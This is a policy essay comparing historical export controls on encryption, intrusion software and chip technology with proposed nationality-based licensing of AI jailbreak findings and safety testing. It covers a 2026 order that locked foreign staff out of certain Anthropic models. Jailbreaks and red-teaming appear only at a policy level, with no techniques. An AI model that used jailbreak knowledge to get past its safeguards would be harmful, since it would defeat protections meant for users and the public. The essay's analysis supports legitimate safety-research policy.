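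On 30 December 1996 the State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) removed non-military encryption from the munitions list, and the Commerce Department took over its control the same day. Commerce treated encryption software more strictly than other software in most ways. For example, encryption programs stayed under control even after publication.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) was more lenient about foreign staff. It counted encryption software as exported only if someone sent it out of the United States or gave it to a foreign country's embassy or affiliate. A company could therefore show encryption source code to a Chinese programmer in California without a deemed-export licence. Putting the same code on a public website did count as an export, unless the site took precautions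 such as checking that each requesting computer was in the United States.

The bureau (later BIS) said it controlled encryption software for what it did on a computer, not for the ideas it contained. That reasoning also suited the government's defence against Bernstein, Junger and Karn, who argued in court that code was speech. The exemption did not cover encryption "technology", such as unpublished know-how for designing a product, so sharing that with a foreign employee could still require a licence.

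The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) removed most of that restriction. American companies could now share encryption technology with their foreign employees in the United States without a licence, including for work on new products, unless those employees were nationals of Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. Chinese and Russian engineers could therefore do the work. Programmers could also publish open-source encryption code online if they sent the government a copy or the web address by the time they posted it.

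### Work done abroad

American companies could import strong encryption freely but had trouble exporting it, so they had a reason to have it written abroad. The National Research Council described several legal ways to do this. For example, an American company could sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which then added the encryption and sold the result. RSA Data Security, a California company, announced that it would help fund Chinese government scientists' work on new encryption software. The council thought this software might be stronger than anything American companies could easily export.

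The rules could also discourage the use of American programmers. A large US bank told the council that an American who worked on its encryption software in England might "taint" it, bringing it under US controls. FreeS/WAN, a 1990s project to add encryption to the Linux operating system, did its programming outside the United States and refused code from Americans. The OpenSSL encryption library grew out of a program that two Australians wrote.

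Critics of the controls often cited a survey by the company Trusted Information Systems, which had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. It had earlier found 450 from outside the United States. The council looked at brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and found serious faults, such as a British program that let users choose a one-character key. But the council had no reason to think that comparable American products were better.

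The survey is good evidence that foreign programmers could make encryption products. It doesn't show how many of them would have done so without the controls, or how many American jobs moved abroad. Most of the other examples come from people who wanted looser rules. But some companies would criticise the controls only in confidence, because they feared that officials would hold it against them when they next applied for a licence, so the public complaints may understate how unhappy companies were.

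### What the delay was worth

Intelligence officials accepted that the spread of encryption would eventually reduce what they could intercept, and they wanted to delay that. Supporters of the controls pointed out that a significant share of the traffic agencies intercepted worldwide was still unencrypted.

The National Research Council agreed that the controls had noticeably slowed the use of encryption abroad. American companies dominated the software market, and very few foreign ones built encryption into ordinary products. People could download separate encryption programs, but these were less convenient, so fewer people used them. However, the major powers wrote their own encryption, which American export rules could not restrict. Most Americans didn't use encryption either, although no law stopped them, so a lack of interest probably explains part of the slow adoption abroad.

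Inman later gave Corrigan-Gibbs a similar account. He said that less foreign traffic was encrypted than the NSA had projected, and that open research did less damage than he had feared. He attributed this to low demand. In hindsight, he said, he would have been more interested in how quickly researchers could provide encryption to protect companies as well as the government.

The public can't weigh the intelligence gained, because the agencies keep it secret. The commercial cost is also uncertain. The council thought the controls affected a market worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year, but the true figure could have been more than 100 times as large.

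The harm to Americans' security is clearer. US law didn't limit the encryption that companies could sell at home, but making and supporting two versions of a product was expensive, so companies often sold everyone the weaker version that they could export. Netscape offered a strong version of its browser in shops, but most Americans downloaded the weaker one because it was easier to get.

The weak version used a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke such a key in eight days with a single $83,000 computer. The machine tested more than 830,000 keys a second, so it could have tried every possible key in about 15 days. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key at the same speed would have taken about 2,700 years.

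### Export-grade encryption in 2015

After 2000 most companies no longer needed weak encryption to export their software, but many left it in. In 2015 researchers found two ways to exploit it.

To qualify for easy export in the 1990s, a program could use public keys of at most 512 bits to exchange secret keys. In the FREAK attack, an attacker between a browser and a website alters their opening messages so that the site sends a 512-bit RSA key. Because of a bug, several major browsers accepted that key even though they hadn't asked for it. Researchers showed they could break such a key within hours for about $100 in rented computing power. When they announced the attack in March 2015, more than a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted were vulnerable.

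Two months later, researchers revealed Logjam, a similar attack on the key-exchange method that Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Most vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number. After a week of computing on that number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

These figures count exposed sites and do not show that criminals used either attack. Programmers share the blame, since FREAK depended on a browser bug and companies had 15 years to remove the old code. But the export rules were the reason the weak keys existed, and those keys endangered Americans as well as the foreigners the rules were meant for.

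A licensing rule for jailbreaks could delay fixes to existing weaknesses in a product, but it would not add new ones in this way.

### The controls on "intrusion software"

Software flaws resemble jailbreaks more closely than ciphers do, because a description of a flaw can help both those who repair it and those who attack. A human rights campaign led to export controls in this field. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists and activists showed that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. In December 2013, the 41 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools connected with "intrusion software".

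The controls applied to systems that create, operate or deliver intrusion software (programs that get past a device's defences) and to the technology for developing it, but not to the intrusion software itself. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) argue in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that the wording could still cover much ordinary security work, including tools that scan programs for flaws.

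The European Union adopted the wording with few changes. In May 2015 BIS proposed a stricter American version that would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The proposal mentioned "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and its definition of the controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities" of computers. Google called the proposal dangerously broad and vague, and other technology and security companies organised against it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that it would restrict research. BIS withdrew the proposal within about two months.

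By then the agreement was also affecting Pwn2Own, a contest in which hackers break into popular devices using previously unknown flaws (Maurer and Diamond, *Data, Interrupted*, 2015). The sponsor, Hewlett-Packard, bought the flaws and reported them to the devices' makers to fix. It withdrew from the November 2015 contest in Japan, citing the complexity of getting export licences in time. Under Japan's rules, it might have needed a licence to send a newly found flaw to its own team in the United States.

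Zerodium, a company that sold unknown flaws to private clients, including governments, then offered to buy the contestants' work. It made no commitment to get the flaws fixed. Hewlett-Packard still sponsored a similar contest in Canada, and Maurer and Diamond note that its withdrawal from Japan may have been partly an attempt to win looser rules. Even so, the incident is unusually direct evidence that a licence requirement can push researchers towards buyers who won't get flaws fixed.

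The companies that the controls targeted responded in different ways. Hacking Team, an Italian seller of surveillance tools, quickly said it would apply for licences. VUPEN, a French dealer in unknown software flaws, said it would sell only to approved agencies in approved countries. Gamma, a British-German company, opened an office in Switzerland and applied for export licences there. The rules therefore had some effect on the surveillance trade, but a company with government clients and export lawyers could comply more easily than a hacking contest could.

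The United States returned to the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate the text. Katie Moussouris, a US delegate, said in a talk reported by the voice-security company Pindrop that the negotiators had "spent hours arguing over a hyphen" and that some countries had become hesitant. She later wrote on her Luta Security site that the 2013 language had accidentally controlled the disclosure of flaws and the response to attacks.

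In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The first term covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, and analysing it with them, but it doesn't cover sharing the flaw with everyone who might want to study it.

BIS issued a new American rule in October 2021 that took effect the following March. The rule included the 2017 exemptions and let companies send many of the controlled items to most countries without a licence, with tighter limits for government customers and for countries such as China and Russia. It also allowed deemed exports to foreign staff, except nationals of a few countries that the US embargoes or lists as state sponsors of terrorism. As with encryption in 2000, BIS kept some control over sales abroad but let companies share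 the knowledge with nearly all their engineers.

### China's duty to report flaws

In September 2021, China began requiring companies that supply software and other network products to report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. The rules also restrict what researchers can publish before a fix is ready, and bar them from giving details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

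The first prominent case came within three months, when an engineer at Alibaba's cloud-computing business found the Log4Shell flaw and told the American foundation that maintains the affected software. The ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the business for six months because it had not promptly told the ministry as well. The penalty gave other Chinese companies a strong reason to inform the government early.

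Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry's system passed flaws on to other bodies, including part of the Ministry of State Security, which runs spying operations. In 2022, Microsoft had argued that the reporting rule was probably one reason Chinese state hackers were using more unknown flaws. Neither finding measures how many Chinese researchers stopped reporting flaws to foreign companies, but both suggest that a government with early access to flaws may use them before they are fixed. This risk also applies to American schemes for reporting jailbreaks.

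China's rule lets a researcher report a flaw directly to the foreign company that makes the product. An American deemed-export rule for jailbreaks would be stricter in this respect unless it exempted such reports.

### From ciphers to jailbreaks

Good encryption protects the people who use it, so wider use makes more people's bank details and private messages safer, even though some criminals benefit too. A jailbreak removes a protection, and its wider use does not in itself make anyone safer. The main argument for freeing encryption products in the 1990s therefore gives little support to publishing working jailbreaks. A jailbreak is more like a method for breaking a cipher, which defenders need to know about but might want to keep quiet until they have replaced the cipher.

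The encryption controls were also easier to make effective than a control on jailbreaks would be, because they could work despite many leaks. In 1993 prosecutors began investigating Philip Zimmermann after someone else posted PGP, his free encryption program, online. They closed the case in 1996 without charges. The National Research Council explained that officials had no reason to fear two copies of a good encryption program abroad, but that 20 million copies might be a threat. The NSA wanted most people to go on sending messages it could read, and a control could achieve that as long as popular products did not include strong encryption.

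A capable group might need only one copy of a serious jailbreak, so a leaky control would do more to stop casual misuse than to stop such a group. Officials also enforced the encryption rules mainly through a few large software companies. The nearest equivalent in AI is a control on the developers that release models, because the people who find jailbreaks are too numerous and scattered to supervise in the same way.

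The effects on researchers carry over to AI more directly, because they came from uncertainty about the law, regardless of whether the knowledge was useful for defence or attack. Merkle and Pohlig gave up their talks over the risk of prosecution, though they were never prosecuted, and Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a contest because it couldn't be sure of getting licences in time. A tester who wanted to share an unpublished jailbreak with a foreign colleague would face the same kind of uncertainty.

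Exemptions reduce that doubt only if people know about them and trust them. In the 1990s, the arms rules were less strict for software that used cryptography only to check a user's identity. One company still removed all the cryptography from a product, including the identity checks, because it expected trouble with export controls. The council found that many software companies had not heard of the exemptions or did not believe they would work in practice.

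## What deemed-export licensing did to the semiconductor workforce

Chip companies have worked under deemed-export licences for decades, and they depend heavily on engineers from abroad. Will Hunt and Remco Zwetsloot estimated in 2020 that about 40% of highly skilled workers in the US semiconductor industry were born in other countries. Many of these workers have become citizens or green-card holders, so the share who might need a licence is smaller.

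### How a chip company complies

If a company in Oregon wants to hire a Chinese engineer to work on lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon, its export staff first classify the technology she would see. A single project may involve circuit designs, recipes for treating silicon and repair manuals, and each may fall under a different entry on the control list or under none. The staff then check whether each entry requires a licence for someone of her nationality and whether an exception applies. Since 2011, employers have also had to state on the work visa petition whether they need an export licence for that person, so the question comes up before she starts.

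If a foreign employee needs a licence, the company sends the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a description of the technology along with her résumé, visa type and list of publications. Other departments can review the application, and the FBI checks its records on request. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that officials also look for signs that she intends to stay in the United States, such as family in the country or plans to apply for a green card.

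Until BIS decides, the company may have to keep the engineer away from controlled work by locking folders, separating laboratory space and holding meetings without her. Some of those barriers remain after approval. GAO found that almost all licences carried security conditions. Standard conditions barred foreign employees from using high-performance computers unsupervised and from seeing technical data on advanced microprocessors or certain lithography equipment. The company also had to write security procedures, and might have to track the engineer's immigration status and record whether she left before getting a green card. Licences generally lasted two years, so an engineer in a long queue for permanent residency could need several.

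These conditions were hard to check. Commerce officials told GAO that their enforcement staff would be unable to tell whether a chip's features were smaller than the licence allowed, or to police conversations between colleagues. Yet Defense Department officials said they would have opposed many of the licences without the conditions.

### Who needed licences

In fiscal year 2001, BIS approved 822 deemed-export applications and rejected three, so it approved 99.6% of those it decided. It returned another 98 without a decision, mostly because the company didn't need a licence or had applied twice. Chinese citizens accounted for 73% of the approved licences. Electronics, the category that includes semiconductors, accounted for 46%, and about 44% of approved licences allowed Chinese citizens to work with electronics.

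The numbers were similar two years later. BIS processed about 846 deemed-export applications in fiscal year 2003, or 7% of its total, according to the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General.

In a second report, in 2011, GAO counted people instead of applications. From fiscal year 2004 to 2009, BIS licensed the release of technology to 3,178 people from 13 "countries of concern". Over the same period, the government approved about 1.05 million visas for people from those countries to do skilled technical work. Electronics made up 25% of the licensed technologies, behind computers (32%) and telecommunications and information security (26%).

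Citizens of one country made up 55% of the people covered by licences. GAO did not name the country, but judging by the 2001 figures, it was probably China. Its citizens received about 149,000 of the visas, and 2,184 of them were covered by licences, or roughly one for every 68 visas. Citizens of another unnamed country, probably India, received about 818,000 visas, and 444 of them were covered, or one for every 1,840. Part of the difference is due to an exception that let Indian citizens see technology without a licence if it was controlled only for national security reasons. The licensing rule therefore applied to foreign engineers in general but affected Chinese engineers far more than most.

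Most skilled foreign workers never see controlled technology, and much of what the rest see needs no licence for their country, so these figures don't show that a million people broke the rules. But officials and company representatives told GAO that many small and medium-sized firms had not heard of the requirement, so some probably released technology without a licence they needed.

### How long companies wait

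BIS has published separate analyses of deemed-export applications, but the recent figures on waiting times cover wider groups of licences. The figures in the table come from BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, testimony reported by Shepardson of Reuters, and Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, which cites data the Semiconductor Industry Association collected from its members.

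| Period | Licences counted | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2022 | All | About 40 days |
| Fiscal year 2022 | Involving China | About 77 days |
| Fiscal year 2023 | All | 38 days |
| 2024 | All | 60 days |
| 2025 | All | 62 days |
| First half of 2025 | Chips for allies such as Canada and Japan | 76 days |

Exporters report longer delays than the official average. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, 56% of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days. The sample leaned towards semiconductor exports, and companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. Even so, the official average is a poor guide to how long a chip company will wait to hire a Chinese engineer, because both the technology and the nationality tend to attract closer review.

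The recent approval rates also cover exports in general, so they don't show how often BIS refuses a licence for an employee. The government approved about 70% of applications involving China in the 2022 fiscal year and denied or returned the rest. The next year it approved 85% of nearly 38,000 applications for all countries. Neither figure can be compared directly with the 99.6% for 2001, which covered only deemed exports and left out returned applications.

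### Too loose or badly aimed?

Government auditors mostly thought the system was too loose. GAO's 2002 report found that Commerce staff had screened about 54,000 visa applications from people overseas in one year and referred 160 cases to field offices. They had not screened people already in the country who changed to a work visa, such as foreign students taking their first job. At least 15,000 people from countries of concern changed to work visas that year to take jobs in science and technology. GAO also found no effective system for checking whether companies followed the conditions in their licences.

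The inspector general reached a similar verdict in a March 2004 report, which warned that the controls "may not stop the transfer of sensitive technology" to foreigners inside the country. One of its complaints was about the technology needed to "use" a machine. BIS read the rules as requiring a licence only if the information covered all six of installing, operating, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing the machine. A company therefore needed no licence to teach a foreign engineer to operate a controlled machine. The inspector general thought this overlooked how much people learn in training.

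BIS asked for public comments in 2005, and companies and universities raised many objections to changing the definition. BIS kept the definition and explained it again in 2006, but the confusion continued, even within the Commerce Department. On Commerce's advice, the National Institutes of Health applied for 37 licences. Commerce spent 17 months processing the applications before telling the institutes that they no longer needed to apply.

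In 2007, the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, which the Commerce Department had set up to review the policy, concluded that the system no longer served its purpose well. Its chairman was Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of the defence company Lockheed Martin. The committee wanted to protect a shorter list of technologies more strongly, and to consider a person's country of birth, past residence and activities as well as their latest citizenship. These changes would have freed many engineers from licensing but subjected others to more intrusive checks.

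According to GAO, the committee thought deemed-export controls could significantly strengthen national security, but it also found that they imposed costs on American companies and universities that their foreign competitors did not face. It reported that 65% of US manufacturers were short of qualified staff, particularly scientists and engineers.

In 2009, a National Academies committee argued that controls designed for the Cold War were harming the security and prosperity they were meant to protect, because the United States no longer led in every field and needed access to foreign research and researchers.

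The auditors asked whether officials enforced the rule, while the two committees asked whether it covered the right people and technology. A rule can cover the wrong ones and also be badly enforced, so the findings are compatible, but they lead to different remedies. More inspections would catch more violations of the existing rule, including harmless ones. A shorter list of controlled technology would let the same inspectors concentrate on what matters most.

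Little had changed by 2011. BIS had started a programme to monitor compliance with licence conditions in fiscal year 2006 but ended it after fiscal year 2007, citing its budget and other priorities. In 2009 its staff screened only 150 overseas visa applications and referred one for further review. Officials told GAO that following up specific leads produced better investigations, but gave it no documents to support this.

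### The exemption for chip engineers in October 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration introduced its broadest controls yet on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. By default, BIS would refuse licences to export the newly listed items there. But the rules let companies in the United States share the related technology and source code with Chinese employees without a licence. This exemption covered only the new requirements, so companies still needed any licences that older rules required.

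BIS consulted the National Security Council, and the departments of Defense, State and Energy cleared the decision. Officials reasoned that access to foreign talent did more for national security than licensing the technology's release to Chinese staff would. They also thought companies already had good reason to protect their secrets, since a leak could ruin the business and lead to prosecution. An employee who sent the technology to China without permission would still be breaking the law.

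The Commerce Department inspector general's *Management Alert* (2023) warned that the exemption could let China obtain the technology, and pointed out that BIS did not check whether companies' internal safeguards worked. BIS then asked for public comments on the exemption, and most commenters supported it, saying that a licence requirement would interfere with recruitment, force companies to remove experienced employees and disrupt projects. The officials responsible for protecting the technology agreed with the companies, even though the companies had an obvious interest in avoiding a new burden.

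A year later, Commerce Department OIG's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) accepted that the exemption was BIS's policy choice, but recommended that BIS reduce the risk, for example with a formal plan. BIS at first declined to write a plan. In August 2024 it agreed with the recommendation and promised more outreach to chip companies, but BIS still had no programme to test those companies' safeguards.

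This decision weakens the case for a broad deemed-export rule on AI. BIS believed that advanced chips could help China's military and was trying to stop their sale, but it judged that requiring licenses for the Chinese engineers who worked on them in America would not be worth the burden. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models contained no such exemption, and officials have not explained why AI engineers should be treated more strictly.

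### Americans working for Chinese chipmakers

The October 2022 rules also barred "US persons", including American citizens and green-card holders, from supporting the development or production of advanced chips at certain plants in China without a licence. An engineer from Shanghai with a green card could therefore learn controlled technology in California without a licence, but might need one to help run an advanced plant in China.

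Steinfeld reports in *CHIPS, China and Choke Points* that within days of the rules taking effect, US equipment suppliers stopped installing machines in Chinese factories and withdrew their workers. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* says that China's main chipmakers scaled back their development and production plans afterward.

The withdrawals are clear evidence that a legal restriction can move skilled people almost overnight. It is harder to tell how much China lost as a result, because the US government restricted equipment, chips and staff at the same time. Steinfeld argues that the controls give Chinese companies and officials a stronger reason to develop the technology themselves.

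The restriction on US persons, like a deemed-export rule, limits who may share expertise. But it applies to work for particular plants, so it didn't require American companies to keep their own staff out of their laboratories.

### Advanced transistors and quantum computers

BIS brought the deemed-export rule back for some newer technology in September 2024. Its new rules covered quantum computers, equipment for making advanced chips, and gate-all-around transistors. The gate of a transistor switches the current on and off, and surrounding the current's channel with the gate gives better control as transistors shrink.

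BIS made several exceptions for foreign staff. Many who already worked for a company on 6 September 2024 could keep working without a new licence. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), that exception did not cover work on the transistor technology by citizens or permanent residents of certain countries, including China. BIS instead covered those workers with a "general licence", which companies can use without an individual application if they meet its conditions.

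For the transistor technology, the general licence covered employees and contractors from those countries whom the company had hired by 6 September. JD Supra's *BIS Implements New Controls on Additive Manufacturing, Quantum Computing* reports that it also covered future updates to the technology, so these engineers could keep up with their projects. Companies had to report their use of the licence to BIS. The licence did not cover a Chinese engineer hired later to do the same work.

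BIS said it wanted to avoid disrupting research already under way, while the government would learn from annual reports who had access. Quantum Computing Report says BIS also recognised that the young quantum industry depends on recruiting from abroad.

Treating current staff differently also makes practical sense, because an engineer who has spent three years developing a transistor already knows most of what a licence would protect. Removing her delays the project and gives her a reason to take that knowledge to a competitor, whereas barring a new hire at least prevents the initial disclosure.

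These provisions let the government learn who has access without first stopping the work, but they don't establish whether those people can be trusted. An AI company could follow the same approach with model weights by reporting which foreign employees can access them and vetting those employees while they continue to work.

### Export rules and hiring discrimination

A company may be tempted to hire only Americans to avoid the licensing process, but the Justice Department has repeatedly warned that export rules don't excuse this. The Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers from rejecting citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many green-card holders because of their citizenship or immigration status. None of these people needs a deemed-export licence, so a company can't use the export rules to justify rejecting them.

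Some employers have misapplied the export rules when hiring. In 2019 Honda Aircraft agreed to pay $44,626 after the Justice Department found that it had advertised some jobs as open only to US citizens, or only to citizens and green-card holders, because it misunderstood the rules. General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in 2023. The department said the carmaker had combined its export checks with its checks on whether people could legally work, and had made green-card holders show a foreign passport when they didn't have to.

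The department issued guidance the same month telling employers to keep the two checks separate. It then sued SpaceX in August 2023, accusing the company of discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs and of wrongly citing export law as the reason. SpaceX denied discriminating, and the department dropped the case in February 2025 before any judge had ruled on the accusation.

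These cases show that people can lose jobs because of export rules even when the rules don't apply to them. But the law's protection against citizenship discrimination doesn't cover most people on temporary work visas, the people likely to need a licence. An employer can often decline to hire them to avoid applying for one. Separate laws against national-origin discrimination still apply, so a blanket refusal to hire anyone from China would be much riskier.

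### What the figures leave out

Licensing figures cannot show how many engineers chip companies would have hired without the rule. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies rarely apply for an export licence unless they expect to get it, because applying is slow and expensive. High approval rates therefore reveal little about the people for whom companies never applied.

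Suppose ten companies each want to hire a Chinese engineer for controlled work. Six hire someone else to avoid waiting for a licence, and the other four apply and are approved. The official approval rate is 100%, even though the rule changed six of the ten decisions. The rate also excludes engineers who took the job but worked on less interesting projects, and those who chose an employer in another country.

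The industry's large foreign-born workforce shows that the deemed-export rule has not kept foreigners out, but their share might have been higher without it. Visa limits, salaries and the supply of American graduates also affect hiring. The official reviews relied mainly on licence records and interviews, so they could describe the burden of licensing but not separate its effect on hiring from the effects of these other factors.

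A better study would compare similar companies or workers under different rules. The September 2024 rule allows one such comparison, because Chinese engineers hired before and after a fixed date face different requirements for the same transistor technology. Researchers could compare how hiring changed after the rule at companies that use the technology and at companies that don't. They would still have to account for other restrictions introduced around the same time.

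The benefits of licensing are just as hard to measure. GAO cited an intelligence assessment that foreign access to sensitive technology had done "significant but unquantifiable" harm to the country. Between fiscal years 2004 and 2009, Commerce fined 14 companies about $2.3 million in total for giving foreign nationals technology without permission. Nine of the 16 investigations that ended in penalties involved citizens of the same country. A company can break the deemed-export rule even if its employee never passes anything to a foreign government, so these cases confirm only that unlicensed releases happened.

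The published figures cover violations and include no identified leak that a licence requirement prevented. Such cases may exist, since a refusal or the threat of a fine could stop a leak without leaving a public record. Of the 160 cases that Commerce referred after screening visas in 2001, it could trace only three that led to warning letters. It refused just three licences that year. Any protection must therefore have come mostly from the conditions attached to approved licences, which officials admitted they could not fully monitor, or from companies deciding not to apply.

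## What nationality rules would do to AI safety research

Chip companies usually know in advance which technology needs a licence, so they can plan their hiring around it. By contrast, Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to the company's newest models in a single evening. A permanent rule on jailbreaks, evaluations or weights would affect some of the people who find and fix flaws in AI models. The harm would depend on how many of them are foreign nationals and how they responded to the rule.

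### Who would need a licence

Just Security cites an estimate by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. IFP's *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) reports that most people in the country with doctoral-level AI skills were born abroad, and that immigrants founded two-thirds of the top AI start-ups.

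As in the chip industry, a licensing rule would affect a smaller share of researchers than these figures suggest, because many people born abroad are now citizens or green-card holders. "Foreign-educated" can also include an American with an Oxford degree. The figures don't separate out these groups, and the companies don't publish their employees' nationalities. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* said that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals and that foreigners work on the models at every major developer, but gave no numbers.

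Chinese citizens would probably have the most trouble getting licences, and they make up a large part of the field. According to a tracker by the think tank MacroPolo, 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences took their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

These figures count AI researchers in general. Safety researchers, who study how models fail and test their dangerous abilities, are a much smaller group, and the share who are foreign nationals could be higher or lower. Many of them work outside the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, is among the most successful organizations at finding jailbreaks. Sending controlled technology to its London staff would be an ordinary export, so counting the foreigners in American laboratories leaves out some of the people a rule would affect.

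### The lockout of foreign staff

Anthropic's foreign employees without green cards could not use Mythos 5 from 12 to 26 June or Fable 5 from 12 to 30 June. Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, so these employees could still use the older Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is a reasonable substitute for writing code, but a tester checking whether Fable 5's safeguards stop a new prompt has to send the prompt to Fable 5. The lockout therefore probably disrupted safety testing more than most other work.

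IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reported that the order affected Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on Claude's character. It did not affect Chris Olah, a co-founder known for his research on what happens inside AI models, because he has a green card. Anthropic declined to confirm details about individual employees.

Accounts from inside the company mostly describe confusion. NDTV, relaying a New York Times report, quotes one employee asking colleagues, "Does anyone know what to believe?" Managers had changed their explanation several times. Some employees first heard that the problem was foreign companies' access to the models, and others later heard that it was a serious security flaw. Several messages were about customers or the company's survival, and none described an experiment that had to stop.

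Employees at other companies worried that they would be next. Yo Shavit of OpenAI wrote that colleagues on visas should plan for losing access to internal models, "and therefore their ability to do their jobs", within a couple of months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) relays a report that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company had argued forcefully with the government and that staying ahead in AI depended on hiring the best people from anywhere. Shavit's warning is good evidence of how exposed researchers felt, but Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff two weeks after the order.

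The repair of Fable 5 is the best available test of whether the lockout delayed safety work. Security experts had expected such a fix to take weeks, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had its new classifier ready 19 days after Amazon's warning, although some of its staff could not use the model they were trying to protect. The lockout may still have slowed the repair. Anthropic was losing business every day, so it had a strong reason to put everyone it could on the problem, and a less urgent safety project might have waited.

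The lockout also covered staff who were making AI more capable. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who called the order "cartoonish", said it was plausibly, though accidentally, the first regulation of "recursive self-improvement", in which developers use AI to build better AI. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took the order as proof that governments can act suddenly against AI companies. But the order didn't distinguish between people making the model more powerful and people making it safer. Slowing only the first group would require a rule based on the work a person does, like the one in the institute's draft treaty.

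### What a licence rule does to a team

A rule on jailbreaks would limit conversations as well as access. Suppose four members of a ten-person safety team need a licence to learn about a new technique. Of the team's 45 possible pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2), only 15 (6 × 5 ÷ 2) could discuss it freely. Restricting 40% of the team would therefore affect two-thirds of its possible one-to-one conversations and every meeting of the whole team.

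Licences would help little with urgent repairs. BIS took an average of 62 days to process export licence applications in 2025, more than three times as long as Anthropic took to fix Fable 5. A company could apply in advance for permission to share a general category of findings, but it couldn't describe a jailbreak that nobody had discovered yet. It would more likely assign urgent work only to people who need no licence, even if others know the safeguards better.

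Just Security points out that staff who run dangerous-capability evaluations already face this problem, because the model's answers may be export-controlled and testers can't know in advance what it will write. To avoid any risk of a violation, a company would have to keep some foreign nationals off the test, even if the model turned out to answer every question incorrectly.

Commerce can prevent most of this harm by exempting developers' foreign employees. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the department's second letter to Anthropic, which removed the licence requirement for deemed exports of Mythos 5 to the company's "foreign national employees" and named no nationality as an exception. Officials had made a similar choice for chip engineers in October 2022. A rule with the same exemption would let a developer's safety team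 keep working together, but Commerce would have to trust the company to watch for leaks.

### Outside testers and universities

People who don't work for a developer would be harder to exempt. Apart from Anthropic's own staff, the second letter covered only listed US organisations and their foreign employees. A foreign doctoral student at an unlisted university, or a freelance tester with no employer, could not regain access to Mythos 5 through it. Officials can more easily list large organisations and hold them responsible, but anyone with an account can find a jailbreak.

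The order also disrupted companies that use these models to defend their own software. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the security and technology industries just as advanced models were about to change how companies find and repair vulnerabilities. Everyone lost access, including Americans. If developers start checking nationality, only half of a security team might be able to use the best tool.

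Universities would also have to protect their fundamental research exclusion. If a developer offered a laboratory early access to a model on condition that no foreign student saw the model's weaknesses, the laboratory could lose the exclusion for that project by accepting. If it refused, outside scientists would not see the model until after its public release. A laboratory with many foreign students would have a good reason to refuse.

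A rule that kept Chinese researchers out would also disrupt a very active partnership. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) cites an analysis by alphaXiv, a company that helps people follow AI research, which found that Americans and Chinese had worked together on AI research more often than people from any other pair of countries since 2018. Most of that work is presumably intended for publication, so the current rules would not restrict it. The risk is that a nervous university might forbid co-authors to exchange drafts or test one another's results before publication, even when the law allows it. Stanford's lawyer gave Merkle and Pohlig similarly cautious advice in 1977.

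### What the China Initiative measured

The closest case with data on its effects is the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022. It was meant to combat economic espionage, but many of its best-known cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties with Chinese institutions. In a 2021 survey cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Engineers and researchers also described customs officials confiscating and searching electronic devices.

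*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. Of these scientists, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, and many who had thought about leaving may not leave.

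In 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began investigating grant holders' undisclosed foreign ties. *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compares the publications of American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with those of similar scientists who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After the investigations began, the first group's output fell relative to the second's, especially when measured by citations. This is better evidence than a survey because both groups experienced the same changes in American science. But the pandemic disrupted contact with China more than with many other countries, which may explain some of the difference.

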